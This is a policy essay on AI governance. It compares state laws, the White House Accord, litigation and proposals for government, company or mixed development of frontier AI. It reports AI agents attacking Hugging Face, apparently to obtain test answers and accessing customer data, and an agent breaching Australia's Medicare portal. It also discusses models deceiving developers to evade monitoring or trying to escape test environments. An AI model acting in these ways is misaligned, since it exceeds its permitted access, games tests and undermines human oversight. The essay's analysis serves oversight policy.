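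California law requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that copies private data but hurts nobody may therefore not have to be reported.

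New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

### The attempt to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

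An executive order can't repeal a state law. The threat to withhold broadband money works like a funding condition, but its purpose is to discourage safety rules. Even if Congress banned state laws about AI, states might still be free to use general laws on fraud and public nuisance against AI companies. California has since used those laws against OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

The US government responded to a series of AI accidents with a page of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

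*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, including for biological, chemical and hacking risks. An internal team and then an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

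The Accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed to some. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they promised to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committees is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have them meet, also by 31 January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

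A company that misses a deadline faces no stated consequence. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but safety advocates objected that this doesn't make it enforceable, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports. A company can also meet the December deadline before anyone has checked a model. Stan points out that it only has to hire an auditor by then, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

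The Accord is nevertheless more specific than many earlier promises, and anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. A signatory that falsely advertised its compliance might also face a lawsuit for deceiving customers. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. According to its text, the Accord's measures may eventually become law.

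Like the voluntary aircraft register of the 1920s, the Accord doesn't bind anyone who stays out of it, including AI developers in other countries.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were running on experimental OpenAI models during a test of hacking ability, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents were apparently trying to get the test answers and that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

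California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua.

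OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of it as secretive. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

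The size of the fines would depend on how a court counted violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. That would be trivial for OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Basu. But a court could instead count every misleading statement to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

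California wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more than the money. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Both remedies are stronger than anything in the Accord, but they come after the harm, and only if the state wins a case that may take years. A licensing body could have set conditions for the tests beforehand.

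The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can still order a company to hand over its records. If a federal laboratory had run the same tests, California would first have had to overcome sovereign immunity, and the federal government could then have claimed that the records were state secrets.

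Other states are using general laws against OpenAI. At least eight had already sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, including children, according to Boone. Florida brought the first of these suits and named Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Those cases concern a product that the public uses, so the Hugging Face case is a better test of whether existing law can be applied to accidents during development.

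### The late warning to Australia

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. The California Attorney General's list of incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack includes attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

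The delay of about three months was much shorter than the secrecy about Sverdlovsk and Hanford, which lasted 13 and 37 years. But during those months Medicare's security staff couldn't investigate the breach because they didn't know about it, and other attackers had time to exploit the same weakness. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know a model was involved.

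Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold. It is much less clear whether a foreign developer must report that its AI agent has broken into someone else's system. A duty to notify victims directly would fill that gap and be fairly easy to enforce, because investigators could compare the date of the breach with the date of the warning.

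### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has been far more forceful as a customer than as a safety regulator. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work on the condition that the military not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain.

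Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to switch, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Officials had previously reserved such labels for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar label that the Pentagon had imposed under a different law. The government had still shown that it could seriously damage a company's business without taking control of the company.

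The government and Anthropic also kept working together. According to The Cairo Review, reports by early June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September. In December it joined OpenAI in announcing weaknesses in cryptography that both companies had first reported to the government.

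The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as being over who decides where safe use ends and strategic necessity begins. A company can restrain a government by refusing to work with it, but only weakly if a competitor will take the contract. The dispute also shows that more government control over a technology does not necessarily bring stricter safety rules, since the government wanted that control so that it could remove a limit.

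### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026, the Trump administration moved back towards testing models before release. An executive order invited companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them. A draft had proposed 90 days, but the president delayed signing it after objections from industry and from Sacks, according to PPC Land. The order creates no licensing system, so a company can decline. However, The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects them to take part.

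The government went further with Fable 5, a publicly released version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials believed users could get around its safeguards and ordered a temporary restriction on access, but did not publish their evidence. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

The Cairo Review argues that nobody had clear authority to settle the disagreement, so officials, intelligence agencies and companies improvised. This was faster than a lawsuit could have been, which is an advantage in an emergency. But when a restriction comes with no published evidence or standard, other developers have little idea how to avoid one. Officials could also use such a restriction to favour a company they like or punish one they don't. Amazon sells its own AI models, so even a sincere warning from it about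 a competitor's product deserves an independent check.

### Government shares and the Genesis Mission

The government could also gain influence by buying shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies. But shares don't necessarily bring control, since the government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

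Public shareholding could make safety rules harder to enforce. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if a regulator delayed the company's next model. Its stake would not necessarily give it the authority to order the company's engineers to stop.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is much closer to a state-led project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. He ordered the department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science on it, and demonstrate it on at least one problem within 270 days. The research covers fields such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology.

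Companies supply much of what the Genesis mission needs. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of its planned supercomputers, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is due to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, half as many as xAI's Colossus had in early 2025, though Solstice's are newer. Genesis gives the government substantial computing power of its own, but it is meant to apply AI to science, not to replace the companies' general models.

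If the department trained a frontier model, it might face little outside regulation. State AI laws mostly would not apply to it, and the Accord covers only companies. The department would probably write and enforce its own safety rules, as it does at its nuclear weapons plants.

### Is frontier AI now state-led?

A project is state-led only if the government decides whether development starts and stops, and also takes possession of the result. Most of the government's recent interventions meet neither condition.

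| Arrangement | Who decides whether development starts and stops? | Does the government take possession of the result? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | No |
| Pentagon contracts | The company | It can use the model, within agreed limits |
| Access before release | The company | No, access is for testing |
| Fable 5 restriction | The company, though officials limited its use | No |
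| Minority shareholding | The company | No |
| Genesis science models | The government | Yes, for models it trains itself |

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's version of the test requires a copy that the government can deploy as it sees fit. The Pentagon did not have one, which is why it was in a dispute with Anthropic. Winning that dispute would have satisfied only half of the test, because Anthropic would still have decided what to train. The reported pause in cryptography research at the NSA's request comes closest to satisfying the other half, but it covered only one subject, and the companies agreed to it.

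Firms therefore still lead frontier AI in the United States, while the state leads science projects alongside them. The strict test understates how much influence the government has gained. A company may now depend on officials for contracts, access to classified networks and a smooth product launch, which can make an informal request hard to refuse. The Cairo Review calls this soft nationalisation and expects AI companies to stay privately owned while becoming more like defence contractors.

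China's government has even less need to own its AI companies, because it can steer them through registration rules, state customers and the allocation of computing power. Taking one over could also drive away the engineers who made it successful. The government's influence over these companies might let officials stop a project, but it isn't evidence that they routinely do so or that they receive the finished models.

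The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards direct control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that regulators discover too late, military dependence on private models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The first has arguably happened already, since Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release over its hacking ability. The government responded by seeking earlier access to new models but left the companies in charge of building them.

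## Should governments, regulated firms or a mix build advanced AI?

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His essay *The Project*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, describes a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government. He expects it to resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright government ownership. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

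Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to determine who wins wars. He thinks that no startup could keep it safe from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command it alone. He also argues that competing companies would struggle to slow down, whereas one project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a time when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. For example, officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the previous model.

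He admits he isn't confident a government would handle this well. His own account of the Manhattan Project gives reasons for doubt. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an initial $6,000, and American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for much of 1941. No AGI project of this kind existed by early December 2026, but his deadline hasn't passed. The workshop of forecasters and policy experts gave a government-led project about a one in three chance.

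The histories support Aschenbrenner on the speed of direct command, since the Manhattan Project applied radiation limits to its workers from the start. An outsider's right to stop the work is the safety rule most likely to fail first. Aschenbrenner suggests involving Congress, most of which didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and requiring Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. This is a weak remedy, since the Atomic Energy Commission's members also needed Senate confirmation and still approved the Fermi 1 reactor despite their experts' doubts.

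### A coalition of democracies

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries before anyone caught up. The note treats this scenario as speculative but too serious to rule out.

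Forethought argues that the possibility of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable, because company boards were not designed to restrain that much political power. A chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, and even a board that kept control would mostly answer to a small group of large shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to take over a successful private project anyway, but in a hurry and without its allies.

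Yet the same note says that a company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can step in. A national project would have no such authority above it. Forethought proposes sharing control among several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and countries outside it would receive benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought stresses that it hasn't weighed all the other considerations.

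A partner's power to restrain the leading country would probably fail first. Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for an alliance. Under this secret pact, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

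Forethought's precedent for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries later gained more power. This precedent is more encouraging, but sharing control of telephone and television links meant giving up much less than sharing control of a decisive weapon would.

### Taking over the existing companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. Senior AI researchers say that their technology might kill everyone, and the public can't see inside the companies to tell whether this is a sincere warning or a sales pitch. Ackerman sees no reason to trust them either way. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few very rich people should control a technology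 that could threaten everyone's jobs, freedom and lives.

Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic is promoting, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That overstates the bill's effect, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company shouldn't choose the level of danger at which the government may stop it.

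Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act. In an earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he acknowledges that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests restoring that power, or using the government's right to have its orders filled first to set contract prices so low that they come close to confiscation. The Fifth Amendment is another obstacle because it requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

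In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that if investors decide the two companies can't make lasting profits, the government should turn their research arms into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres as utilities, much as many towns run their water supply. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Schneier and Sanders don't want the government to race towards AGI, and would have it train models only when the public benefit justified the cost.

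Under either plan, victims' ability to sue would probably be the first safeguard to fail, because sovereign immunity would protect a government-owned OpenAI. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight, but Congress can also grant exemptions from rules, as it did when it exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority's dam. If Congress waived immunity, victims could sue whether or not the oversight committee took an interest.

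Public water utilities broke monitoring rules more often than private ones did, which also makes the comparison with utilities less reassuring. But government facilities improved after regulators punished them under the Clean Water Act, so outside enforcement of a public AI utility could still be worthwhile.

### Rules inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but sets out the rules the government would need if it did.

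| Rule | How it would work | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Staff report on a schedule, after each large increase in computing, and when a listed ability appears | Project leaders |
| Emergency stop | Any technician can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs senior approval | The project's board |
| Checkpoints | Teams must show that a model is safe before they train it, use it or give it new access | The board, by a supermajority |
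| Audit | A specialised inspector general checks whether staff follow the rules | Congress, using the inspector's reports |
| Dissent | Staff can challenge a decision anonymously through a representative | A technical panel, and courts if the law protects staff |

She also proposes a team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, separate from the people managing that risk. Other parts of the project would plan for crises with foreign powers, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and limit what AI systems may do in AI research.

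The emergency stop would let even a junior engineer halt training at once if they saw a model trying to escape its test environment. The engineer would act through a colleague who has no contact with the model, so can't be persuaded by its arguments, and would have to justify the halt within about an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but the need for senior approval limits the delay any one person could cause.

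The checkpoints also put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Technical teams would have to persuade the board that the next step was safe, whereas before *Challenger* flew, engineers had to persuade reluctant managers that a launch was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet show that models much more advanced than those of 2025 are safe, so she expects the project to need pauses. The board would face the most political pressure when deciding whether to pause, because it would be giving up time in a race without proof that the model was dangerous.

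An Act of Congress would make the AI board's decisions binding and give its members the same access to data centres, staff and information as the contractors on site. This would be a large improvement on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the Department of Energy can refuse. Vacancies on the nuclear board give the department more freedom, but if an AI project needed the AI board's permission to continue, vacancies would stop the project unless the law let officials proceed without a vote.

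A president could still fill the board with members who would approve everything. Hastings-Woodhouse would require members to have technical expertise, but experts disagree widely about AI risk, so a president could find qualified people who see little danger. Long, fixed terms like those of the Navy's reactor chiefs would help only if the president couldn't dismiss members for their decisions.

Employees who report dangers might be the best protection against a compliant board. Existing law protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer may have good reason to worry about a model without knowing when or how it might cause harm. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants the law to cover internal dissent channels explicitly,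 because the government's office for whistleblowers calls the legal protection for these channels "untested".

### Companies under general rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full government ownership and partial stakes. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people discover which ideas work through competition, in which many companies try different approaches and most fail. A government that co-owned AI companies would have to pick which firms and methods to support, and Thierer expects politics to replace competition. He also sees a danger to free speech. He would address AI's risks through taxes or regulations that apply generally.

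The Clipper chip, a flawed design that the government promoted, is a good example of what worries him. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also supports his fear that officials would use their power over AI companies for political ends. But competition did little to improve computer security, because companies earned more by being first to market than by being careful.

If companies build AI under general rules, honest reporting of accidents will probably fail first. OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it reported to investigators. Lawsuits under the general laws Thierer favours, such as California's, usually begin after someone outside the company notices the harm.

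A general duty to report accidents would fit Thierer's approach, and a confidential reporting system like aviation's would be a useful addition. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of unsafe incidents from pilots and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they have more reason to be candid with it. An independent body could collect reports of AI companies' near misses in the same way, while a compulsory rule covered serious accidents. The system would still depend on people using it, and Army pilots near Washington filed no reports of near collisions before the 2025 crash.

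### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to companies but letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous project. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company, which could pause without losing a race, or several, which would limit each other's power.

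He gives three reasons for the model. It relies on property and company law, which courts already know how to apply, rather than new institutions. It gives powerful people everywhere a stake in the project's survival, and might make rival countries a little less eager to race. It is also close enough to the present situation to be feasible before AGI arrives.

Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none.

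Those figures are a better guide to who would profit than to who would have control. One of Bostrom's illustrative designs includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, and founders could receive some of them. If founders held 1% of the company in these shares and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting power should ideally be widespread too, but the company's early owners would have little reason to give it up.

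He also accepts that poor people could buy few shares, that rival countries would probably keep their own AI projects, and that enormous profits could tempt a government to break its promises. Regulation might also be too slow once AI began improving quickly. But he compares the model with realistic alternatives rather than an ideal, and argues that a national project would give rivals an even stronger reason to race.

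The protections against confiscation could also weaken safety enforcement. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments jointly switch off the American ones if the US government seized the company. American inspectors would find it harder to reach servers abroad. He also intends share ownership to give politicians and wealthy investors a reason to oppose nationalisation, but they would lose money if a regulator delayed a model.

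An order to delay a profitable model would probably be the first part of this arrangement to fail. Congress has repeatedly extended its ban on general passenger-safety rules for commercial spaceflight, which is a warning for AI. To keep oversight fast enough, Bostrom proposes government representatives inside the company or a permanent oversight board. The NRC's resident inspectors show that on-site oversight can work at nuclear plants. They can't own shares in the plants they inspect, and the representatives Bostrom proposes would need the same restriction.

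### Control by degrees

AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the US government was unlikely to take over the whole AI industry, because the companies were too large and their AI laboratories too closely tied to the rest of their businesses. They expected the government to add controls one at a time as its worries about national security grew, a process they called soft nationalisation. The government might vet staff, restrict customers, allocate computing power, require security measures or buy shares. They didn't endorse any of these controls.

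A critic replied that leaders who became frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome the legal and financial obstacles to a full takeover. Cheng and Katzke accepted that this could happen, but thought it would probably take several years of smaller steps. They pointed out that a government can control the uses it cares about without owning a company. So far, the Accord, early access to models and the restriction on Fable 5 fit their forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. Sam Altman has said that nationalisation doesn't seem very likely on the current path, but that close partnership with governments is important, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

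This arrangement keeps competition and lets the government act before it fully understands the danger. But controls chosen for national security, like the earlier ones on satellites and cryptography, may not prevent accidents. Vetting an AI company's staff would make theft less likely but wouldn't stop an experimental model from attacking another company.

Regulatory independence would probably fail first, because the same government could be a company's customer, promoter, regulator and shareholder. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Supporters of public stakes in companies, such as Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits. President Trump told TIME that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the same interview threatened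 penalties for rogue AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Owning shares in AI companies and fining them would work against each other. If the government owned half of a company and fined it $1 billion, the private owners would bear only about $500 million of the loss. The government would collect the fine but lose about $500 million through its own shares. A separate regulator would help if its budget and appointments didn't depend on the officials who manage the shares.

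### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's staff, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He thinks elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders are a much better check than the special boards of AI companies. OpenAI's board failed its first real test when it dismissed Altman and then had to take him back.

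Bostrom replies that a national project might not stay under democratic control. AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence and much of the military, which could help a leader seize power. Such automation also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about officers, since software that replaces them will refuse an illegal order only if designed to. Bostrom would rather have a company and a government that can each restrain the other. Aschenbrenner answers that nobody controls nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own arsenals.

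The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly supports each position. A judge could protect Anthropic when it refused a government demand, which couldn't have happened inside a government project. But the Pentagon quickly found another supplier in OpenAI.

Ackerman doubts that companies and the government are such separate powers, because he sees the AI industry becoming part of the national security state. His remedy relies on expanding a president's emergency powers, which is dangerous because the next president could use them for something Ackerman would hate.

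In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the head of an AI company to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, a policy that most Americans dislike. The head of an AI company can also make a decision that harms millions of people, although the harm would come later, through those who misuse the model. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a president wouldn't solve that problem.

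Gibbons is more critical of other uses of the analogy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but she argues that the government instead needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to releasing a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. A Manhattan Project for AI could therefore be as secretive and rushed as the original without giving the government the same control over the finished product.

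Hastings-Woodhouse's rules offer a partial solution, whoever builds the system. One person could stop a training run, but restarting it or using a new model would require many people to agree. The rules do less to prevent leaders from misusing a model that has already passed its safety checks. She limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become another centre of political power, and leaves elected officials to decide how to use the technology.

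### Matching the rules to the builder

No single safety rule would work equally well for every kind of builder.

| Remedy | Builder that needs it most | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate regulator with security clearance | A government project or its contractors | Civilian review of the Navy's reactor designs |
| A waiver of immunity | A government project | The 1992 law on federal hazardous waste |
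| Rules that don't depend on public money | Companies without federal grants or contracts | National rules on possessing dangerous pathogens |
| Protected reports of near misses | Every builder | Confidential reports from pilots |

Changing who builds advanced AI could leave gaps in these protections. If the government took over a company in the middle of a training run, for example, the Accord and most state laws would no longer clearly apply. Employees might also lose some protections for reporting dangers just as a new security classification made disclosure riskier.

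The rules on dangerous pathogens avoid much of this problem because they apply to anyone who holds a listed pathogen, including a government laboratory. Congress could write a similar law for anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful AI model. The law could give inspectors security clearance, waive immunity in advance and keep the same reporting duties after a takeover. Inspectors can find the data centres needed for the largest training runs, but copied models would be much harder to track. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China.

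Such a law would probably be easier to pass while companies still build the models, since nuclear power got a separate regulator only after private companies had entered the industry.
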